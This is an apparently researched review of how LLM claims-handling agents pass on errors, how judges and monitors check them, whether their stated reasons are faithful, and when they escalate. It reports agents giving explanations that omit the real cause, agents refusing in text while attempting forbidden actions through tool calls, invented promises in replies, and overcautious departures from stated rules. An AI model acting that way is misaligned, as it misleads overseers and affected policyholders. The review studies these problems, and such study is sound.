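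Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this is a general problem with how agents pass on work. An agent may be weighing several possibilities, but a form field or tool call records only the one it chose. The tidy format then makes a guess look reliable, because people and programs tend to treat a completed field as if someone had checked it.

Adding a confidence score would help only a little. A field that reads "14 days or more, 60% confident" does not show that the doubt is about when the leak began, or that the plumber might be able to settle it. *LProp* (2026) similarly argues that a score alone leaves out the alternatives a later step would need to revise the judgment.

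In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how hard it becomes to detect errors as agents pass them on. They set up a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text, and the fourth reviewed it. Only the first agent had access to the filings. After it finished, the researchers planted 346 errors by changing some of its figures.

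In one example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the third attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the fourth approves the report as well reasoned. To find the error, a reader would have to trace the explanation back to the calculation, and then to the original cost figure.

GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones detected 91.9% and 67.1%. In the final report, 23.7% of the errors escaped both checks, though some of those wrong figures may have dropped out before that stage. In a later experiment with another model and no checks, about 39% of the planted errors did not survive to the end.

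In that later experiment, 58.4% of the errors survived when the only check came at the end, and 16.2% survived when there was a check after every handover. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the method of checking. But timing was not the only difference, because the check at the end could only report errors, while the earlier ones also passed corrections to the next agent. The checks also relied on reference figures. An insurer has no correct answers to check a new claim against, although it could compare each summary with the original document. A wrong number is also easier to check for than a "may" that has been dropped. The agents in these experiments used older models.

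A handover can also mention a doubt and still remove its effect. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied tasks in which one agent had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing approval. When a summary or plan passed this finding on, the next agent often treated it as minor and carried on. In the leak case, the equivalent would be the note "start date uncertain, exclusion applies". The researchers also found that the final action could be acceptable even when the handover had lost the requirement, for instance because the last agent had instructions to check for approval itself.

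The opposite error also occurs. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of the summaries agents write for themselves during compaction contained rules that the record contradicted, such as an approval requirement that nobody had imposed. A claims agent working from such a summary could escalate a case because of a nonexistent rule.

Often the information that would correct the mistake is available, as the plumber's report was in the leak case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes 95 failed runs by groups of agents, with AI tools doing the annotation. Most faults entered early. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. Agents noticed a problem in about a third of the runs but never then removed the false information.

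### What judges miss when they see only the outcome

Operators with many cases may use another language model, called a judge, to check an agent's work. The cheapest way is to give the judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested what such a judge can find.

He built a simulated refund desk with seven tools and a written procedure. A scripted agent handled every request correctly. A program then made one change to a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund, and replayed it to obtain a faulty version. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 for each of six types of fault. Because each faulty run came from a correct one, Mohammadi could compare the judge's verdicts on the two:

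Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

Four types of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the correct originals just as often, so Δ was zero. The judge was reacting to something in the request or the reply, such as a full-price refund, and not to the fault.

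A more capable model could not do better on these faults, because the judge sees exactly the same text in the faulty run and the correct one. Likewise, in the leak claim, a judge that sees only the claim form and the rejection letter cannot distinguish the householder's case from one in which the plumber was certain.

Mohammadi then gave the same model the whole run and told it to check each step. The model flagged all 200 faulty runs whose replies were unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of an operator's cases were faulty, a 3.6% false alarm rate would make almost half of all flags false.

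The judge's instructions mattered as well as the information it saw. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ for these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, was told to check each step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It found 99% of the faults, but it flagged so many runs that its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from sound ones.

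The step-checking judge could check every step without checking the agent's reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise to its message. The judge flagged nine of these runs, eight of which contained the same sentence about a voucher. In one run it missed, the reply said that the agent had canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A judge like this might also approve a run in which the agent rejected a claim for a good reason but gave a false one in its explanation, like the letter about late reporting in the earlier example.

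The judge also did worse on faults that nobody had planted. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based check found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of the 13, along with four of the 47 runs that had passed the check. The judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47. In most of the faulty runs that the step-checking judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as though it had resolved the request. These are small numbers from one simulated desk, and the same model was both agent and judge.

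## Whether an agent's stated reasons match the causes of its decision

An operator who wants to know why an agent rejected a claim will usually start with something the agent wrote. Researchers call how well such a text matches the cause of the decision its faithfulness. A faithful text can describe a bad decision. If an agent rejects a claim because it misread the policy, and it writes down that reading, the explanation is faithful and the policyholder can dispute the reading. An unfaithful text may read just as well but lead her to dispute the wrong point.

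### Chain of thought, summary and explanation

Most current models can write a chain of thought before they answer or call a tool. In it they restate the task, try an approach, check it and sometimes drop it. The model's provider may then use a second model to summarize this text. The agent may also write an explanation after it has decided, such as a log note or the letter to the policyholder.

An agent's chain of thought, a summary of it, and the letter the agent writes can differ a lot. Suppose that at step 3 of the leak case the chain of thought quoted the plumber's "may have begun" and then shortened it to "began". An engineer reading this would have found the error. A summary might mention only that the agent had read the plumber's report. The letter, written six steps later, cites the exclusion.

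Insurers that build on the best-known American models cannot read the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models and Google's *Gemini thinking*, all current developer documentation, describe similar arrangements in which the customer can get a summary but receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form, if at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek returns the chain of thought itself, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

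| Provider | What a customer can read | What arrives by default | What a customer can keep of the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary | No text on newer models, a summary on older ones that think | An encrypted copy |
| OpenAI, hosted models | A summary, if the model supports it | No text | An encrypted copy |
| Google | A summary, which may be empty | No text unless the customer switches summaries on | An encrypted representation |
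| DeepSeek | The chain of thought | The chain of thought, in thinking mode | Readable text |

The encrypted copy lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning when the customer sends it back. An insurer can store the copy for years without learning what it contains. The insurer can see how many tokens, or word fragments, the reasoning used, because OpenAI reports that number and both companies charge for the tokens.

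Anthropic uses a different model to summarize the agent's reasoning and says the summary preserves the key ideas. Customers cannot check this because they cannot read the original reasoning. Some Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. If an insurer turns summaries on, these notes arrive in the same form as the summarized reasoning, so the insurer cannot tell them apart.

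An insurer might tell the agent to write out its reasoning in the answer, but several recent Claude models may refuse a request for their internal reasoning. The insurer can presumably still ask for a short rationale, though that would be an explanation written for a reader, not the chain of thought.

The other way to get the full text is to use an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which a company can download and run itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the model's raw reasoning, which the company does not offer for the models it hosts. An insurer that runs such a model can store the full reasoning, but it still has to find out whether it matches what caused the decision.

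### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer and compare it with the model's stated reasons, so researchers began by creating cases in which they had planted a cause themselves. They added a hidden cue to a question, then checked whether the cue changed the answer and whether the model's reasoning mentioned it.

An insurer could do the same with invented claims. Suppose it runs 200 claims twice, the second time with a line in the file that the team leader expects a rejection. In 40 claims the decision changes from payment to rejection. If the agent's text mentions the line in eight of them, then

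share of used cues revealed = changed decisions whose text mentions the cue / all changed decisions = 8 / 40 = 20%

The reasons given for the other 32 rejections leave out the deciding factor. A few of these decisions might have changed by chance even without the added line, so the insurer would also need to rerun the claims without it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used planted cues to show that a chain of thought can omit a cue that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for reasoning models, whose chains of thought often mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model had used it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that reasoning text can mislead.

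These experiments showed that a fluent chain of thought can leave out a decisive influence. They don't measure how often this happens with ordinary claims, where nobody has planted a cue and several influences act at once. The method is also becoming less useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models fall for such cues less and less often, and a model that ignores the cue leaves nothing to score. They quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. Better resistance to cues doesn't necessarily make reasoning easier to check. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

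In another test from 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the chain of thought probably did little to produce it. An insurer cannot run this test on Claude's hidden reasoning, because Anthropic does not let customers edit the reasoning they send back.

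Tests of this kind also need many repetitions. Runs differ by chance, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a change in punctuation alone can alter an answer. A single changed answer therefore proves little about the reason the researcher was testing.

### Poker agents that restate a rule and then break it

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for contradictions within an agent's own text, which requires neither a planted cue nor access to the model's internals. Wang measured separately whether the agent's conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether the agent then does what it concluded.

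The agents played Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator. Poker suits this purpose because a program can estimate a player's equity, roughly the chance of winning the hand, by dealing the unseen cards at random many times. Wang's program did so 500 times per decision. A player can compare equity with the pot odds, which express the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

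A player who must add 10 chips to a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. Under Wang's reference rule, a player folds if equity is below the pot odds, raises if it is more than 0.05 above them, and calls in between. Wang uses this rule as a fixed standard for comparison and does not claim it is the best way to play.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands, filling all four seats at a table under four different sets of instructions. One set told the agent to reason in prose, write its decision on a separate line and then repeat it in the format the simulator executes.

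How often the action contradicted the stated decision depended almost entirely on how Wang read the decision. A simple program that searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" found a contradiction in 26.4% of the Haiku decisions it could read and 22.0% of Flash-Lite's. When Wang used the separate decision line instead, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner puts its reasoning in a different field, so Wang could use only the decision line, which gave a rate of 1.4%.

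The search program took the last phrase it found. An agent may consider calling, folding and raising before it settles on one, so the program often recorded a move the agent had already rejected. In about half of Haiku's responses, it found no usable phrase. Judging by the margins of error, Haiku's two figures come from different runs with different instructions, so more changed between them than the way the decision was read. Flash-Lite's two figures are consistent with a single run, and its mismatch still fell to about a twelfth.

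The low figures mainly show that a model copies its conclusion correctly into a machine-readable format, since the agents wrote the same decision twice within a few lines. Under other conditions, an agent's actions can contradict its words. Cartagena and Teixeira observed agents that refused a forbidden request in their text while attempting to carry it out through tool calls.

The larger problem was in the step from the reasoning to the conclusion. In a second experiment, every agent had to write four labeled lines giving its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The instructions supplied the rule, which matched the reference. Haiku made 2,032 decisions over 150 hands. Of the 1,928 that were fully readable, 62.1% agreed with the reference action. For both Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner, Wang sorted the errors that had all four lines by where they arose.

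| Where the error arose | Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated equity was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| The decision broke the rule that the agent had just restated | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| The hand was close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule, which required a raise when equity was above 0.217, and then called. It also wrote that the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents did not justify raising.

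Of Haiku's 218 rule violations, 99.5% were cautious, meaning that the agent called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise given its own numbers. Most were not close calls, with estimated equity exceeding the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average. Wang argues that an agent that could not compare two numbers would err in both directions, so Haiku must have been letting qualitative doubts override the rule. That is plausible, but the 99.5% may overstate the asymmetry. When the rule requires a raise, the only possible mistake is a cautious one, so the figure depends on how often the rule required Haiku to raise.

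Wang then told some agents to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. They broke it in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for agents at the same tables without this instruction, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The habit persisted, as 96.4% of the remaining violations were cautious. Wang also explicitly told the agents to raise even with a weak-looking hand, so they may have been obeying an order to raise more often rather than a general order to follow rules.

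Wang also found that agents given a decision rule but not allowed to write out their reasoning did not reliably play closer to the reference. This finding is weaker than it looks because the agents' rule let them call or raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference required a raise once equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and still be marked wrong.

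### What the poker results mean for claims

An insurer that wants to compare an agent's decisions with its actions should have the agent enter each decision in a fixed field and read it from there, as Wang did. A program that infers the decision from a case note will find false contradictions, because a good note on a difficult claim discusses both paying and rejecting it.

A reviewer can also check the reasoning without knowing the right answer. Suppose the agent in the leak case had written that the start date was uncertain, that the exclusion requires a leak of at least 14 days, and that it was rejecting the claim. A reviewer could see that the conclusion does not follow, even if nobody finds out how long the leak lasted.

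The leak case as it actually happened would pass both checks, because the mistake was in a premise. In poker this would be an input error, the most common kind for both models in the table. Wang could identify input errors only because a simulator supplied the correct equity, and the closest equivalent for a burst pipe is the plumber's report.

The poker percentages do not carry over to claims agents. Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner differed by a factor of four on broken rules, and newer models are now in use. A poker agent also receives the whole situation in one message and compares two numbers, while a claims agent collects facts over many steps and has to interpret the wording of a policy. In *InsClaimBench*, models made some wrong decisions after judging every rule correctly, which suggests a similar weakness in claims. However, those models gave their answers in separate requests and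 were not contradicting something they had just written.

An insurance claim also has no obvious cautious mistake. Rejecting the claim saves the insurer money, paying it avoids a complaint, and escalating it avoids both decisions. An insurer would have to measure which of these its own agent tends to favor. If the agent favored rejection and cited a clause in every letter, reading the letters one by one would probably not reveal the pattern.

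Telling a claims agent to apply the rules mechanically could also do harm. The poker agents' doubts counted as errors because the standard used to judge them did not allow for doubt. In the leak case, though, doubt about the start date should have stopped the rejection. An agent told to reject every leak of 14 days or more, and to add no caveats, would be less likely to notice that the 14-day figure was a guess.

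Wang's example hand shows how a neatly labeled record can give the wrong reason. The line labeled "rule" states the rule Haiku was supposed to follow, but the comment about marginal strength more likely explains the call. An insurer that stored only the labeled lines would lose that comment. The same could happen if a claims agent filled in a form stating which clause it applied.

An agent's stated reasons can be consistent with its decision without having caused it. For example, an agent might lean toward calling from the start and then write an equity estimate that makes calling look right, and its four lines would still agree with each other. Wang's check can show that stated reasoning did not determine a decision, but showing that it did requires re-running the agent with something changed.

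### Evidence that explanations help on average

Mayne and colleagues think that researchers have concentrated too much on finding faults in explanations. They argue that an explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if an agent explains that it rejected a claim because the leak lasted more than 14 days, a reader should expect it to pay for an otherwise identical leak that lasted three days.

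Their test has a model answer a question and explain its answer. Other models then predict how it will answer a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions worse.

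The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most came from existing tables of data about people, with tasks such as judging whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One set contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group or another. For the tables, the second question in each pair used a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real records avoids a weakness of earlier tests, which inserted random words or produced patients whose details made no medical sense.

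Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The result held when the predicting models read chains of thought instead of explanations meant for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend, so an insurer can't assume that paying for a stronger one will bring more faithful reasons.

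Some of the remaining gap comes from chance variation between runs. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate how well a perfect predictor could do. For Qwen3-32B, the ceiling was 77.8% and the actual gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the ceiling was 91.0% and the actual gain was 34.9%. Most of the gap must therefore come from the explanations or from how the predictors used them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model can explain itself better than an outsider could. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how that process went. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain.

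This is evidence against the idea that self-explanations are only plausible stories that any model could tell, but the advantage is small. Other models' explanations achieved gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, so most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. The advantage may also have a simpler cause than the "introspection effect" that the researchers suggest. A model that tends to give weight to age may both decide by age and mention age in its explanation, without observing its own decision.

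### What an average is worth in a disputed claim

In the same study, Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predicting models to the wrong answer about the second question. This happened in about 7% of cases for the frontier models (5.8% to 8.8% among those listed) and in up to 15.1% for the smallest models.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. GPT-5.2's choice depended on sex even though it had cited a neutral rule, and a reader who saw only its first answer would have had no reason to suspect this.

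That example was not typical of the errors, though an insurance regulator would worry about it more than about the average. On the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts, and are not hiding a bias.

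The average result is useful to an insurer that wants to understand its agent in general. A team that reads a few hundred explanations should learn something about what the agent tends to reward and penalize, and could use that to decide which kinds of claims to test. But the average gain varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and subject the explanations gave no measurable help or made predictions worse. The tests did not include insurance claims or models working as agents over many steps.

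The householder with the leak needs to know whether one particular letter is misleading. If 7% of 10,000 rejection letters were misleading in this sense, 700 policyholders would receive one, and neither they nor the insurer could easily tell which letters those were. The models' stated confidence might help a little, since Mayne and colleagues found in early experiments that explanations were more useful when stated confidence was higher. They also caution that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

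Her letter would probably also do well on their test. Because it cites the 14-day exclusion, a reader would correctly predict that the agent would pay for a leak that clearly began yesterday. The reader would be wrong only about files like hers, expecting a plumber's "may" to make the agent hesitate when it did not. A test that draws its second questions from ordinary claims might include few such files.

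People are also poor at noticing bad explanations by reading them. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which readers found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They recommend treating an explanation as an argument to examine, not as a report of how the model decided, and consider explanations insufficient on their own when an agent makes high-stakes decisions without a human.

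On that view, the letter is still somewhat useful because a handler can check its account of the leak against the plumber's report without knowing anything about the agent.

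## Why agents escalate cases and what reviewers are told

When an agent escalates a claim, it leaves someone else to decide whether the policyholder gets paid. The choice to escalate or not has its own ground and cause, and sometimes a stated reason. The agent in the first leak case could have passed the claim to a handler, but nothing in the file shows why it didn't.

### When a review is worth its cost

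Let p be the probability that the agent's own decision is right, E the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a reviewer's time. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it escalates, the cost is R. The agent should therefore act only when

(1 − p) × E ≤ R, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − R / E

The escalation threshold is 1 − R / E. If a review costs $30 (R) and a wrong decision costs $600 (E), the threshold is 1 − 30/600 = 0.95.

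An agent can apply this rule correctly and still lose money. Suppose it estimates that it has a 97% chance of being right. It expects errors to cost 0.03 × $600 = $18 per claim, which is less than the $30 price of a review, so it acts. If it is right only 85% of the time, errors cost 0.15 × $600 = $90 per claim, three times the price of a review.

The threshold also depends on whose costs the insurer counts. An insurer that counts only its own losses, and knows that few policyholders complain, might put the cost of a wrong rejection at $60. The threshold then falls to 0.5, and the agent may reject claims when it is barely more likely to be right than wrong.

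### Eight models with the option to escalate

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how language models make this choice. They gave eight models yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or a guest had canceled a hotel booking. Each model first made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

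Most trials included a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. This let the researchers control how confident a model should be. For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
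| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

The values over 100% come from extending a straight line fitted to the results. They mean the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not explain the differences. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

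No threshold in the table is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models what errors and reviews cost. But an insurer that switched models could greatly change how many policyholders reach a human, without changing any of its rules.

To estimate the models' confidence, the researchers removed the hint and measured how often each model escalated. They then matched that rate to the accuracy figure that had produced it earlier. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

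GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of comments. An insurer that checked only the average would miss both errors.

These self-estimates are indirect and may include influences unrelated to confidence. Some models' escalation rates went up and down as the accuracy stated in the hint rose, so something other than accuracy was affecting their choices.

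### What instructions and training changed

The researchers next let two of the models reason for longer and told them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. Under that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model's choice matched this rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
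| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs made little difference unless it could also reason about them. So an insurer can't assume that an agent will act on its costs just because the instructions state them.

Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98.3% of the time on every set of questions, including a set about films that was not used in training.

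However, this success depended on the hint. Without it, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. Overall it still chose correctly about 84% of the time, but this fell to between 48% and 68% when errors cost four times as much as escalating. The training had taught it to apply a threshold but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. In the leak case, the agent has no hint about how often a rejection based on a report like the plumber's turns out to be right.

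### Agents that don't notice what is missing

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked their models directly whether to escalate, but a working agent usually has to notice for itself that it needs help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, they removed three to five necessary pieces of information or made them unclear. The agent could ask for this information through a tool, and another language model answered in the role of the human.

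Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks and asked for about 61% of the missing information, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked for about 14%. On the programming tasks, no model asked for more than 37%.

The researchers chose tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so the drop does not show how often agents fail at ordinary work. Newer models have also come out since. But the study shows that an agent can be good at a task and bad at noticing when it lacks something.

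Claude could often see the gaps only once it was doing the work. It asked about 61% of them when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the database task. Similarly, the doubt about the date first appears in the plumber's report, not in the householder's claim form. The agent's best chance to ask about it is at step 3, just before it leaves the word "may" out of its summary.

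### Why the confidence and the threshold stay hidden

An operator sees only whether an agent escalated a case. An agent that escalated may have been unsure, or fairly sure but cautious. One that acted without escalating may have had good reason to be confident, or it may have been overconfident or willing to take a risk.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that confidence and threshold were largely independent, so knowing one doesn't reveal the other. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, overestimated itself and still escalated most cases. To separate the two, the researchers needed many trials in which they controlled the accuracy figure, which a single claim can't provide.

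The researchers describe the agent's behavior as though it compared a confidence with a threshold, but neither number need exist inside the agent. It may instead have reacted to a phrase in the file or a line in its instructions. Asking the agent how confident it was only produces another stated reason. Even a written rule may not reveal the agent's habits, since the poker agents restated a rule and then played more cautiously than it required.

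Two agents that are about equally accurate can need very different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### An attempt to make both numbers explicit

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes that a separate program calculate the confidence and the threshold while a model works. In his design, a small model hands a task to a larger one when it is likely to fail. After each token, the program updates B, its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be right:

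log(Bₜ / (1 − Bₜ)) = log(B₀ / (1 − B₀)) + λ(e₁) + λ(e₂) + … + λ(eₜ)

B₀ is the small model's usual success rate. Each e is a signal from the model, such as how evenly it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. The function λ turns each signal into evidence, which is positive if the signal is more common in runs that succeed and negative if it is more common in runs that fail. The program learns λ from past runs whose results are known, because a model's raw certainty is not a reliable guide to whether it is right.

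The simplest version of the rule compares escalating now with letting the small model finish. In the notation used above, the small model should escalate when B is below

q − R / E + (cost of the remaining steps) / E

Here R is the cost of escalating and q is the probability that the receiver, whoever takes over the case, gets the answer right. If the receiver is always right and no steps remain, the threshold is 0.95, as before. If the receiver is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.85. An agent that is right 85% of the time then gains nothing by escalating, because both options cost $90 on average. The cost of escalating is $30 for the review plus 0.10 × $600 = $60 for the receiver's errors.

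Shaikh also proves that, with the threshold above, misjudged confidence adds an expected cost of at most E times the average gap between the estimated and the true probability. In the earlier example, the gap is 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12, so the limit is $72, and the actual extra cost was $60. He concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the decision rule.

To simulate failures that look confident, Shaikh gave 30% of failing runs the same signals as successful runs. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks escalated fell from 47% to 37%. An operator watching only the escalation rate might think the agent had improved.

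He then tested a simplified version, with a fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone and the large one 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, with 37% of tasks escalated to the large model. Escalation happened, on average, less than a third of the way through the small model's answer. This approach used about 30% fewer tokens than waiting for the small model to finish each answer before deciding whether to escalate. The actual saving is less certain because the count treats tokens from both models as equally expensive.

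The confidence estimate was useful but far from perfect. When one successful run was compared with one failed run, the estimate was higher for the successful one about 76% of the time. The large model also solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed, or 56%, well below its usual rate. Human reviewers could also do worse than usual on claims that are hard for the agent, since those claims may be hard for them too.

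An insurer could log B and the threshold for every claim, which would be more useful than "needs review". But many commercial model services do not provide the token probabilities that this method needs, and the insurer would also need past claims with known correct answers. In the leak case, B might still be high at the end, because the long leak appears as a fact in the agent's context. Even if B were low, the handler could not tell from it that the doubt concerned a date.

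### What a handover note contains

Suppose the agent was right to escalate the second leak claim. The handler still needs to know why she has it.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes what three customer service products pass on when a case is escalated. Microsoft's Copilot Studio can transfer the conversation history and relevant variables, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. This information helps a colleague continue the conversation, but the product descriptions don't show that anyone checks whether the colleague has understood the case. A conversation history may also leave out what the agent did between messages, such as summarizing the plumber's report.

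*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things a handover should contain at a minimum. For the second leak claim, they might look like this.

| Part of the handover | Example |
|---|---|
| The original task, word for word | Decide an $8,400 claim for floor damage from a leak |
| What the agent has done and where it stands | It has checked the policy, the claims history and the fraud score, but not the start date |
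| The reason for escalating, with evidence | The exclusion applies from 14 days, and the plumber wrote that the leak "may" have begun weeks earlier |
| The saved state of the run | The agent can continue once the handler has answered |
| A next step, marked as a suggestion | Ring the plumber |

The third row shows the actual cause if a program escalated the claim under a fixed condition, because the program can record which condition applied. If the model chose to escalate, the row shows only a stated reason, which may not be the actual cause.

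*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how people and agents work together, has the agent choose a category when it declines to decide. The categories include insufficient evidence, conflicting policies and limits on the agent's authority. A handler who saw "insufficient evidence" would at least know not to start with the fraud team, but wouldn't know to contact the plumber. Counting how often each category appears across many claims could also show an insurer that its agent lacks a tool or that a policy is unclear.

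The protocol also lets an agent ask a narrow question with preset answers instead of handing over the whole case. The agent could ask the handler when the leak began and then finish the claim itself. If nobody replies in time, the agent uses a default answer. A default of "14 days or more" would lead it to reject the claim, as the faulty summary did, so whoever sets the default may be deciding claims without knowing it.

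### How the agent's account affects the reviewer

A handler could treat the same file differently depending on the note she receives. She might read that the leak began weeks ago, that the exclusion appears to apply and that she should confirm the rejection, which gives her a conclusion to agree with. If she reads instead that the plumber was unsure about the date and that someone should ask him, she knows there is a fact to check.

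People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes in its review of oversight research. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found anchoring in an experiment on pathology decisions. Participants' judgments moved toward the AI's predictions whether or not the AI was accurate, and time pressure strengthened the effect. Participants who reported more professional experience relied on the AI less.

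*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A claims handler may be able to confirm a rejection with one click but have to phone a plumber to question it.

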